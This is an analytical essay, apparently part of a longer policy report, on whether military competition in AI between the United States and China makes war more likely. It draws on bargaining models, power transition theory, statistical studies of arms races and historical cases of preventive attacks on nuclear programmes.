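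*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024) concludes that three-power systems are more warlike than systems with two powers or with many. It finds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and that when one power suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to prey on it. The historical evidence on three-power systems is thin, and the study draws on only three cases, one from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two from China in the third and sixth centuries AD. None of those states had nuclear weapons, which make a declining power far more dangerous to attack.

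Nuclear weapons may not keep alliances from shifting, however. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014), a mathematical study of when alliances hold together, concludes that nuclear weapons alone do not make a network of alliances stable. In its model, another factor, such as trade, must help explain why so many countries, including those without nuclear weapons, live in relative peace.

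### The United States, China and Russia

Nuclear weapons already show the difficulty of balancing three powers. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* cites Pentagon figures of roughly 200 Chinese warheads in 2020 and about 600 now, with 1,000 possible by 2030. It argues that equal limits for all three countries would not be stable. Washington won't let China and Russia each match it, because together they would have twice as many warheads, and China and Russia won't accept a combined total below the American one.

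Andrew Krepinevich illustrates the difficulty in Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each have 1,550 warheads, and the United States builds up to 3,100 to match the other two combined. Russia would probably want the same security, and would need 4,650 warheads to match 3,100 American and 1,550 Chinese ones. If China then did the same, it would need 7,750. After one round, the total would have grown from 4,650 to 15,500, and the United States would be further from matching the other two than when it started.

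Facing two rivals also raises the number of weapons a country needs to survive a first strike. Krepinevich uses a 1964 American estimate that 400 surviving weapons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. If the United States had to retaliate against China and still deter Russia, it would need 800. In an arsenal of 1,550, about 52% would have to survive instead of 26%. The United States could double its arsenal or make its existing weapons about twice as likely to survive, for instance by keeping more of them on submarines at sea. If AI made submarines easier to find, the second option would become less attractive, and all three countries would have more reason to build weapons.

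American experts disagree about how much this arithmetic matters. Lowther and Cimbala, in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, want the United States to match China and Russia combined, because they see the two as increasingly close partners. They admit that nobody knows whether Beijing and Moscow would coordinate the use of their nuclear forces. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, think the existing arsenal is enough. If deterrence depends on what would survive an attack rather than on equal totals, three countries can all be safe even though they cannot each match the other two combined.

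A third power can also discourage a first strike, since an attacker uses up weapons and becomes more vulnerable to the country it has not attacked. But Krepinevich points out that this deters a government less if it expects to be hit anyway, because by waiting it may end up facing two rivals with its own arsenal badly damaged.

AI makes this triangle more unequal. By Segal's figures, the United States and China have about 90% of the world's GPU cluster performance, and all other countries, including Russia, share the rest. Russia can match the two in nuclear weapons but not, for now, in AI. If the United States and China push each other forward, both may gain an advantage over Russia even if neither gains one over the other, and the balance between them would do little to reassure Russia.

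### Nuclear states that fall behind in AI

Like Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons and little prospect of leading in AI. Katzke and Futerman's third condition for avoiding war, that rivals still hope to win the race, does not hold for them.

A direct attack on a superpower's AI programme would probably be suicidal for most of these states, so they are more likely to protect themselves in other ways. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, since it could make retaliation more certain. States could also build more weapons. Krepinevich expects that India might respond to China's growing arsenal, and Pakistan to India's. He thinks even 500 weapons in the hands of a smaller power would make the whole system much less stable. Danger could therefore grow elsewhere even if the two leaders were balanced.

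### Nobody has yet seen a sudden, decisive gain

This case depends on AI producing military gains large and sudden enough to upset a nuclear balance, which it has not done so far. Katzke and Futerman concede that if the gains came gradually, other states could keep up and preserve rough parity. Perry World House argues that the pace of AI matters less than the pace at which armed forces can absorb it, which it expects to be slow. Fearon, in another chapter of the RAND collection, doubts that even AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power.

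AI progress would also have to fall within a certain range of speeds to cause a preventive war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China might miss its chance to respond if American progress were too fast, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and act. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who doubt that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, still allow in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous periods before rivals have adapted.

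Those who fear a race reply that leaders only have to believe in such gains. Rendall and colleagues write that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Brundage thinks a government might attack on incomplete information if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, also stresses what leaders believe.

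This answers part of the objection, because governments have often acted on false beliefs about their rivals. But a government would have to hold the belief strongly enough to prefer risking nuclear war to waiting. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, they would more realistically fear American dominance while remaining quite unsure about it. Such a vague fear seems more likely to produce larger arsenals and faster alerts than a deliberate attack. It would be much more dangerous if a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, had already brought the two sides close to war.

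## Whether equal power or one state's clear lead is safer

Many scholars of war think war is least likely when one state is clearly stronger than its rivals and most likely when a rival has nearly caught up. If they are right, peace is more likely if the United States keeps a long lead over China in AI, whereas balance-of-power theory implies that peace is more likely if China closes the gap.

### Power transition theory

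A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, set out this view in *World Politics* (1958). He argued, in a passage that Powell quotes, that a much stronger state "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that a much weaker one would be foolish to fight. Both can see how a war would end, so the weaker state gives way.

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) argued that war becomes more likely when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. The dominant state uses its strength to build an international order to its own liking. A rising state may resent that order for decades without being able to change it. Once it is about as strong as the dominant state, it has a real chance of winning a war and may decide to fight one.

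In *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a master's thesis at MIT, Fogg (2009) writes the theory as three conditions multiplied together. Power must be shifting between two states, the two must matter to each other, as Germany and France do far more than Nicaragua and Madagascar, and one of them must be dissatisfied. Because the conditions are multiplied, a shift in power without dissatisfaction should pass peacefully. Supporters of the theory usually cite this lack of dissatisfaction to explain why Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it.

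The historian Geoffrey Blainey reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Causes of War* (1973). He thought that states fight when they disagree about which of them is stronger, and that near-equals have the most room to disagree. A rough calculation supports his view. Suppose that a state's chance of victory equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, that each side loses 0.1 of the value of what is at stake by fighting, and that each underestimates the other's strength by 40%. If A and B are equal, A puts its chance of victory at about 0.63 and B puts A's chance at about 0.38. The gap of 0.25 is larger than the combined losses of 0.2, so no settlement satisfies both. If A is nine times as strong as B, the same errors produce estimates of 0.94 and 0.84, which are close enough for a settlement.

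Supporters of power transition theory count the Franco-Prussian War, both world wars and the Iran–Iraq War among their cases. According to Fogg, some also count the Cold War, as a transition without war. If both war and peace support the theory, its supporters need a way to tell in advance which rising states are dissatisfied. They have also had trouble deciding which states matter to each other. One well-known version put China and India in separate regions because of the Himalayas, although they fought a war in 1962, when they were nearly equal in power.

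### The argument for a secure American lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of this argument for AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects whoever leads on superintelligence to have a decisive military advantage, and the period around its arrival to be volatile and dangerous. In his view, a "healthy lead" would give the United States and its democratic allies some margin for error. He also thinks that only American leadership offers a realistic path to a nonproliferation regime, a set of rules to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading.

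The point about margin for error is the more persuasive of the two. A country with a two-year lead can spend a year testing its systems and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow. Even Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, accept this.

The US government has adopted a similar goal. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. US limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips should help by slowing Chinese developers. But the order gives economic as well as security reasons, and a government can want dominance without believing that it prevents war.

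Some power transition theorists believed that American strength in general could keep the peace. The publisher of *Parity and War* (1996), a collection that Kugler and Douglas Lemke edited, advertised its research as showing that effective American guidance could ensure peace for the next century. The great powers have not fought each other in the thirty years since, but China's power is now so much closer to that of the United States that the same theory would predict a more dangerous period.

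A lead can also frighten trailing states into attacking before the gap widens, which is Katzke and Futerman's main objection to racing. Washington could promise not to exploit its advantage, but Beijing would have no obvious way to enforce that promise.

Organski's reasoning does not really answer this objection. He expects the weaker state to give way because it has no hope of winning a war, but China has about 600 nuclear warheads and could devastate the United States even if it were years behind in AI. An American lead would produce the peace he describes only if it grew large enough to make Chinese retaliation fail, and China would have the most reason to act shortly before that point. Most estimates put the current American lead in AI at well under a year.

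Organski was also describing an existing lead that other states have adjusted to. The United States would still have to build the lead Aschenbrenner wants, at least if a lead of a few months is too short to count as healthy. Powell's model helps explain why this difference matters.

### How Powell weighs the two views

Preponderance theorists emphasize that a weak state is willing to give way, while balance-of-power theorists emphasize that it faces bigger demands. Powell asked which effect is stronger when governments choose their demands with the risk of war in mind.

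In his model, as in Fearon's, A and B bargain over territory worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war takes everything. A already holds a share q and B holds the rest. They take turns proposing a new division, and the state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counter-offer, or attack. Both know A's chance of victory, p, but each knows only its own cost of fighting, not the other's.

A state is dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than from keeping what it has. For A, whose cost of war is a, this means that p − a is greater than q. Because war is costly, A and B cannot both be dissatisfied. If each knew the other's costs, the satisfied state would offer the dissatisfied one just enough to prevent war. When costs are private, the satisfied state has to guess how much is enough. A larger offer makes war less likely but may give away more than necessary.

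Powell calculates the risk of war between risk-neutral states, which care only about average outcomes. Each thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose that A once had a 0.7 chance of victory and holds 0.7 of the territory, which leaves B with 0.3. B has since caught up, so each now has a 0.5 chance of victory. If A offers nothing, B attacks if its cost is below 0.2, because it then expects more than 0.3 from fighting. The chance of that is one in five. If A raises B's share to 0.4, the risk falls to one in ten, and at 0.5 it disappears.

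What A does depends on what a war would cost A:

- If war would cost A 0.2, standing firm gives it 0.7 with 80% probability and a war worth 0.3 to it with 20% probability, or 0.62 on average. Handing over enough to remove all risk would leave it with 0.5. A stands firm.
- If war would cost A 0.8, standing firm is worth only 0.50 on average. Raising B's share to 0.4 is worth 0.51, slightly better than either standing firm or giving B a full half. A makes a partial concession and accepts a 10% risk.

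In general, a satisfied state whose cost of war is c chooses a risk of war of (1 − c)/2, or the full risk of standing firm if that is smaller. In the example, every A with a cost below 0.6 concedes nothing and runs a 20% risk. Above 0.6, the risk falls steadily to zero as the cost approaches 1, averaging 10%. The overall probability of war is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

The same calculation shows that if d is the gap between p and q, in either direction, the probability of war is d − d² for any d up to 1/2. For larger gaps, the probability stays at 1/4 because the satisfied state makes big enough concessions to stop the risk from growing.

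| Situation | p | q | d | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally strong and hold equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A is stronger and holds more | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B has caught up, but A still holds more | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| A has pulled further ahead | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| A is certain to win, but the shares are equal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

War is least likely when the division of goods between two states mirrors the division of power. Equal power is therefore safest only if the states also hold equal shares of the goods, and a clear lead is just as safe if the leader's share is large enough to match. Powell shows that this holds for any beliefs about costs and for states that dislike risk, although exactly how the likelihood of war varies with the distribution of power depends on his assumptions.

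### Catching up and pulling ahead

AI that lifts a weaker state to parity can therefore make war more likely until the two sides redivide what they are competing for. In the example, the risk of war rises from 0 to 0.16 when B catches up and returns to 0 once B holds half. This is close to Organski's account of the dissatisfied challenger, except that here parity alone does not raise the risk.

In the model, a state that extends its lead creates the same risk of war. If AI raises A's chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.9, the gap is again 0.2 and the risk is again 16%. A is now the dissatisfied state because it expects more from war than it currently holds, and B has to guess how much to give up. Much of the debate about American primacy concerns whether China would attack if it fell behind. Powell's result raises the possibility that the leader could also start a war, because it believes its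 new strength entitles it to a larger share.

Catching up can also reduce the risk. If A and B hold equal shares and A suddenly gains a 0.7 chance of victory, the risk rises to 0.16. It falls back to zero if B copies A's advance before anyone fights. So the same Chinese success in AI could raise or lower the risk, depending on q.

Nobody knows what q is for the United States and China. It would have to cover Taiwan's separate status, American alliances and bases in Asia, trade rules and much else. Many of these arrangements date from a time when the United States was far stronger than China. If they still reflect that older balance, a gap has probably already opened, and further Chinese gains would widen it. But Chinese leaders may value some of these arrangements highly, including the trade that helped make their country rich. Powell admits that his theory explains why the status quo matters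 but gives no way to measure it.

The figure of 0.16 also assumes that a government's losses from fighting might be almost zero, which is hard to believe of a country that could lose its major cities, so it is not a forecast of war between nuclear powers. Powell shows that the risk is zero whenever the gap between p and q is smaller than the lowest losses that either side might suffer. If everyone were sure that each side's losses would be at least 0.3, a gap of 0.2 would carry no risk. Nuclear weapons may therefore allow a fairly large gap between the United States and China without a risk of war. The safe gap would be smaller if AI made retaliation less certain, or if leaders came to see the prize as much larger.

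Several of the model's other assumptions matter for an AI race. It includes only two states, so it can't test the argument that coalitions restrain an aggressor. Power stays fixed during the bargaining, which rules out an attack by a state that expects to grow weaker. Neither side gains by striking first. Because both sides know p, the model excludes the disagreement about relative strength that Blainey considered the cause of war. Powell treats this last point as a reply to Blainey, because in the model states that agree about their relative strength can still fight.

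### Why every theory can be right somewhere

Other theorists got different answers from similar models. In 1992 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman analysed one in which domestic politics fixes each state's demands in advance. They found that war was least likely when power was uneven, and that dissatisfaction with the status quo made no difference. Uneven power should have this effect if a stronger state doesn't raise its demands, because the only remaining change is that the weaker state is more willing to give way.

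In the same year Fearon analysed a model in which one state seizes something and leaves the other to accept the new situation or go to war. The other state can't restore the old division. Fearon found that the distribution of power had no effect on the probability of war. The old division doesn't affect the first state's choice of how much to seize, and it takes less from a stronger opponent and more from a weaker one.

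The schools disagree partly about how governments behave. Organski's view fits best if leaders demand much the same things however strong they become, and Powell's if they demand whatever they think they can get. Leaders probably do some of each. China claimed Taiwan when it was far too weak to take it, which looks like a fixed demand, but governments have often expanded their aims as their armies grew.

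Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, reached a more general version of this conclusion. Some political scientists had argued that war is least likely when power is equal, others that it is least likely when power is unequal, and others that the distribution of power makes no difference. Wagner showed that each claim follows from some plausible set of premises, so which one is right depends on the situation. He thought it matters most whether the terms of a compromise would themselves change the balance of power and how many states have an interest in the outcome.

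Compromises over AI could easily change the balance of power. Suppose B has caught up with A, as in the earlier example, and A offers it more of the disputed goods. If those goods include advanced chips, B's AI will improve. A might give up 0.2 of the total, expecting its remaining share of 0.5 to match its 0.5 chance of victory, but the chips could cut that chance to 0.4. By Powell's formula, the risk would then be 0.09 rather than zero, and B would have grounds to ask for more. A government that foresees this may refuse to concede anything. A deal over Taiwan would raise a similar problem because the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips. Concessions over fishing rights or tariffs would probably be safer, though they may not be what the dissatisfied state wants.

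The number of interested states also matters. Japan, Taiwan and other American partners would have a stake in any new division between Washington and Beijing, and could obstruct a bargain that suited both.

### Statistical studies of parity and war

The historical studies that Powell lists contradict one another about whether equal power or a clear lead is safer. Siverson and Tennefoss, who covered 1815 to 1965, found equal power safer. Kim, who studied great-power wars, including those between 1648 and 1815, found a clear lead safer, and Moul found the same for disputes among Europe's great powers from 1815 to 1939. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found equal power safer in the nineteenth century and a clear lead safer in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relation between the distribution of power and the risk of war in disputes between 1815 and 1976, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita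 and Lalman.

Mansfield found that war was most likely when power was moderately concentrated, and less likely when it was very even or very concentrated. This suggests that a modest US lead in AI could be more dangerous than either parity or a large lead. However, Mansfield measured how concentrated power was across the major powers as a group, not the balance between two rivals.

Powell thinks the studies may disagree because most of them ignored the status quo. For example, the stronger state in each of two pairs might have a 0.7 chance of victory. In one pair it holds 0.7 of the disputed goods, and the risk of war is zero by his formula. In the other it holds 0.5, and the risk is 0.16. If a researcher counts both pairs as cases of preponderance, the average risk will depend on how many of each the chosen period contains. That average may well differ between periods, which could explain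 the change that Singer and his colleagues found between the two centuries.

The same data can support both answers. In *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, Miles Williams examined confrontations between pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, including threats and shows of force as well as wars. He found that the stronger state in a pair was more likely to start a confrontation, as balance-of-power theory predicts. But he also found that confrontations were more likely between states that were more equal in power, as power transition theory predicts. Williams says he does not really know why the results differ.

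The two results may not conflict. Suppose each state in an equal pair starts one confrontation per thousand years, while in an unequal pair the stronger state starts 1.2 and the weaker one 0.3. The stronger state is more likely to start a confrontation than the weaker one, but the unequal pair has 1.5 confrontations in total, compared with 2 for the equal pair. An imbalance could make the stronger state more aggressive and still leave the world slightly more peaceful, because it makes the weaker one much more cautious.

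Williams found that the effects were tiny. By his estimates, doubling one state's strength relative to another raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6%. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23, and having a major power in the pair multiplies them by about 3. The balance of power may well matter more to great powers than to most pairs of states, which have never had a serious quarrel. But his results suggest that equality by itself explains little of the peace or war of the past two centuries.

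Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that parity causes conflict. States tend to become independent in regional clusters, as in South America in the early nineteenth century and Africa in the 1960s. Neighbours that develop under similar conditions end up with similar strength, and their relative strength then changes little. New neighbours probably also have more to quarrel about, such as unsettled borders. Parity and disputes would then appear together even if neither caused the other. When Gibler accounted for the conditions under which states became independent, the link between parity and disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He also found no link between parity and war.

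This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the general record to show that equality is dangerous. It is less relevant to an AI race, because Gibler's explanation depends on relative power having usually been almost static. Fogg studied how fast relative power changes, using more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, and found that war was more likely when it shifted faster. He also found that the dissatisfied state often did not start the war, although power transition theorists had usually expected it to. Both findings fit the idea that declining states attack while they still can. But Fogg did not examine AI or anything like it, and the correlation could arise partly because states build up quickly when they already expect to fight.

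Most of these later studies also measure strength with the Correlates of War index, which would barely register a lead in AI.

### Statistical studies of arms races and war

A competition to stay level is an arms race, so it also matters whether arms races tend to end in war. Researchers usually take a list of disputes in which states threatened or used force, and compare how often the disputes became wars when both sides had been building up their forces and when they had not. The political scientist Steven Miller brings several of these studies together in *simple tests for arms races war* (2025) and adds a test of his own.

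Michael Wallace started much of the argument in 1979 with a very strong result from 99 disputes. Paul Diehl challenged him in 1983, and Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by applying different measures of arms races to different lists of disputes. Miller's test covers confrontations between strategic rivals and counts one as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

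| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997), one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's figures are almost certainly too stark. He never published his measure of arms races, other researchers could not reproduce it, and it probably counted some one-sided build-ups as arms races. He also split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of states, so a few very large wars supplied most of his evidence. One of these disputes was between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way.

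Diehl concluded that there was no clear relationship between arms races and war. But only 13 of his disputes followed an arms race, and 23% of those became wars, which is close to the share Sample and Miller found in larger samples. If arms races made no difference, a gap as large as Diehl's between disputes with and without an arms race would still appear by chance about three times in ten. A gap as large as Sample's would appear about once in 3,000 times, and one as large as Miller's even less often. Diehl's sample therefore seems too small to detect a link, which makes his result weak evidence against one.

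Sample found a significant link between mutual build-ups and disputes becoming wars, whichever measure or list of disputes she used. Removing the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also noticed that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. Miller's result is in the same direction, though he warns that he is still adjusting his measure of military build-ups. None of these studies supports the idea that mutual build-ups make a dispute less likely to become a war.

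An arms race is a fairly weak warning sign of war. In every study except Wallace's, roughly three-quarters or more of the disputes that followed an arms race did not escalate to war. In Miller's data, 180 of the 200 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

It is hard to tell whether an arms build-up caused the war that followed it. Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998 after a build-up that Miller tentatively dates to 1996. The build-up may have made war more likely, or the two governments may have armed because they already expected to fight. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* argues that political conflicts drive both arms races and wars. In the 1930s Hitler wanted to rearm while Britain and France did not, and then use his superiority for wars of expansion. Britain and France began to rearm in 1935 and 1936, hoping to deter him and make him negotiate. The arms race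 preceded the war, but it would be strange to blame the war on Britain and France's decision to respond.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by asking researchers to find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. An indirect link is quite plausible. Miller, following the political scientist John Vasquez, thinks build-ups deepen mistrust, strengthen hardliners at home and leave leaders fewer peaceful ways to settle a dispute, often over territory. On this account, the dispute comes before the arms race, which then makes it worse.

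Wars can also cause arms races. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI by showing other governments what the technology can do on the battlefield. A future researcher might then find that AI build-ups and wars are correlated, even if the wars came first.

All of these studies start with disputes that actually occurred, so they leave out any that an arms race prevented by making both sides more cautious. They may therefore understate the case for military competition. By Sample's figures, a dispute after an arms race is about three times as likely to become a war as any other dispute. An arms race could still reduce the total number of wars, but only if it prevented more than two-thirds of the disputes that would otherwise have happened. The Cold War might be an example of deterrence on that scale,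 although the United States and the Soviet Union still had plenty of dangerous disputes during their arms race, including over Berlin and Cuba.

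## When an expected shift in power leads to a preventive attack

A government that expects to fall behind a rival has to compare a war today with the deals it can hope for later. The rival cannot make a binding promise not to demand more once it is stronger. Most shifts in power are too small to be worth a war, however, so this commitment problem does not make every decline dangerous.

### How large the shift has to be

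Suppose A is rising and B is declining. They are equally strong today, so A's chance of victory is 0.5, and a war would cost each of them 0.1 of what is at stake. By the time they next bargain, A's chance will have risen to 0.75, where it will stay. B can reason as follows:

1. If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
2. If B waits, A will be able to get 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 by fighting, so A will refuse any deal that gives it less.
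3. The most B can keep after the shift is therefore 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.
4. Since 0.35 is less than 0.4, B attacks.

Both states would be better off if A promised B half of everything permanently and kept the promise. B doesn't believe the promise, because A would gain by breaking it. But if A's chance of winning a war rises only to 0.65, A will later insist on 0.55 of the total. B can then keep up to 0.45, so a peaceful deal is possible.

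In symbols, B attacks if 1 − p₁ − b > 1 − (p₂ − a), where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of victory before and after the shift, and a and b are the costs of war to A and B. This simplifies to p₂ − p₁ > a + b, so the declining state attacks when the rise in its rival's chance of victory exceeds the two sides' combined cost of war. If the combined cost reaches 1, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. Between equals, a combined cost of 0.5 is enough to rule out a preventive attack, because A's chance of victory can rise only from 0.5 to 1. The risk of a preventive attack therefore depends heavily on whether nuclear retaliation keeps the cost of war high.

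Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the condition generally. Bargaining fails when the increase in what one side could secure by force exceeds what both sides save by not fighting. He finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars. It also explains why first-strike advantages are dangerous, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which lowers its own chance of victory.

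The exact threshold depends on how war causes damage. In one of Powell's versions, war destroys a fraction of the goods themselves, so victory is worth less and a shift in the chance of victory matters less. If war destroys a fifth of the goods, the threshold is 0.25 instead of 0.2, and a rise in the chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.75 just reaches it.

These thresholds assume that B hardly discounts the future. Otherwise A could prevent an attack by giving B all the goods until the shift is complete. If that period accounts for 5% of the goods' total value, B can get 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.38, by waiting, which is less than the 0.4 it can get by attacking. If it accounts for 10%, B can get about 0.42 by waiting and has no reason to attack. A slower shift gives A more time to make such transfers.

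War happens more easily in Fearon's original version because the rising state sets the terms. After a rise to 0.65, A would leave B only what B could then get by fighting, which is 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25, so B would rather fight now for 0.4. If B hardly discounts the future, almost any lasting rise causes war. B could avoid this if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting bad terms, but by then it would do better to give in. Even the most generous deal that A would keep therefore cannot prevent war beyond Powell's threshold, and war can still happen below it if A demands too much.

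Neither state in these models is greedy or misinformed. They agree about how strong each is and will be, and B attacks partly because of that agreement. B may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of oil would have given it great bargaining power. Similarly, China could fear what a much stronger United States would demand over Taiwan or trade without expecting an American invasion.

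### Giving away some of the new strength

A rising state may have good reason to limit its growth or share the sources of that growth, because doing so may prevent an attack. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too.

Compromise is harder when a small concession would greatly change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. According to Powell, a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance only slightly. War requires a sudden shift in the balance, and a fairly large one if fighting would destroy a lot.

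Some sources of strength in AI can change hands gradually. A government could let a rival buy advanced chips in small batches and stop if the rival abused them. It could not do this with a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because a rival that has copied them has the whole model and cannot be made to give it back.

### Slow shifts can add up

Powell's condition concerns the shift in power between one bargain and the next. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that small shifts can also cause a war when they accumulate, so even a slow rise is not always safe.

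Suppose A's chance of victory rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight yearly steps of 0.05. Each step is far below the threshold of 0.2, but A can wait eight years, after which fighting would give it 0.8. If both governments discount the future by 2% a year, that prospect is worth 0.68 to A today. B cannot count on keeping more than 0.32, so it prefers to fight now for 0.4. At 5% a year, A's prospect is worth only 0.53, so B can keep up to 0.47 and they can avoid war.

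A patient government might therefore attack because of a long series of modest gains in a rival's AI, none of them alarming by itself. However, the calculation assumes that B can respond to its decline only by fighting. B would have eight years to build up its forces, copy its rival's technology or find allies, and balance-of-power theorists would expect it to do all three.

### How a constant delay can become a growing lead

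A state can fall further behind in strength even if its lag in time stays the same. In the invented example of a six-month stall, where each side's chance of victory equals its share of their combined strength, A's chance was 0.59 with yearly doubling and 0.80 with doubling every three months. If B is always exactly six months behind and AI speeds up progress from the slower pace to the faster one, A's chance rises from 0.59 to 0.80.

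A speeds up first and quadruples its strength in the six months before B reaches the same pace. From then on, the ratio of A's strength to B's stays at four to one.

A's chance of victory has risen by 0.21, just above the threshold of 0.2. If B attacks before the change, it expects 0.31. If it waits, it can keep at most 0.30. This difference is so small that a modest temporary concession from A could remove it. Under Powell's version, with a threshold of 0.25, B would not attack. The result also depends on how strength affects the chance of victory. If a state's chance depended on the square of its relative strength, as in some simple models of combat, A's chance would rise from 0.67 to 0.94, and this increase would exceed both thresholds.

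Some measures of AI are improving almost this fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. That figure comes largely from software tasks and does not measure military power. If military strength doubled every 3.6 months, A's chance in the example would be 0.76, which is 0.17 higher than with yearly doubling. That rise is below both thresholds.

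A race can also cause war without any shift in power. Powell describes how this can happen when the long-term cost of deterring a rival exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. Suppose two equal states each hold half of the disputed goods and must spend 0.12 of the total to stay level. Peace is then worth 0.38 to each, while war is worth 0.4, as before, if the winner no longer has to arm. Even a perfectly maintained balance could in principle fail because it was too expensive. This is unlikely between nuclear powers, since neither could expect to eliminate the other without suffering unacceptable damage.

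### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Before the First World War, German leaders expected such a shift. Russia was enlarging its army and extending its railways towards Germany, and planned to finish the main part of this work by about 1917. Fearon argues that Germany had reason to worry even if Russia never attacked. A stronger Russia could have supported the Slavs of the Balkans more aggressively, which threatened the unity of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for peace, but the promise was not worth proposing because a stronger Russia could have broken it, and Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy.

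Fear of Russia's growth probably did not cause the war by itself. When the crisis began in July 1914, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. This hope fits poorly with a plan to fight Russia before it grew too strong. Fearon concludes that the fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, and that it may have led to war only when combined with other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about what the others would do.

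The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Even if he was right, his claim covers only the declines in power that ended in war. Britain, for example, lost its industrial lead to the United States in the same period without attacking it. Jack Levy, a political scientist whom Fearon cites, argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

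Fear of falling behind in AI could also make a government less willing to back down over Taiwan, even if it had no plan to attack.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes resemble AI programmes in that governments can often see, years in advance, that a rival may gain something that would greatly increase its power. Governments have sometimes attacked to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons, and sometimes held back.

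| Programme | State that felt threatened | What the target could do in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | Overrun much of Western Europe | The United States did not attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Fight a large war in Asia | American officials considered a strike and decided against it |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Very little, because it was at war with Iran | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor |
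| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Shell Seoul, the South Korean capital | The United States considered a strike, then negotiated a freeze |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Fire missiles at Israel | Israel bombed a reactor, and Syria did not retaliate |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Fire missiles at Israel and American bases | Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites |

These are only the best-known cases, but the expected losses from attacking seem to have mattered a great deal. The Soviet and Chinese bombs changed the world balance of power more than an Iraqi bomb would have, yet of the three countries only Iraq was attacked. The size of the shift mattered too, since Israel is small and saw a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons as a threat to its existence.

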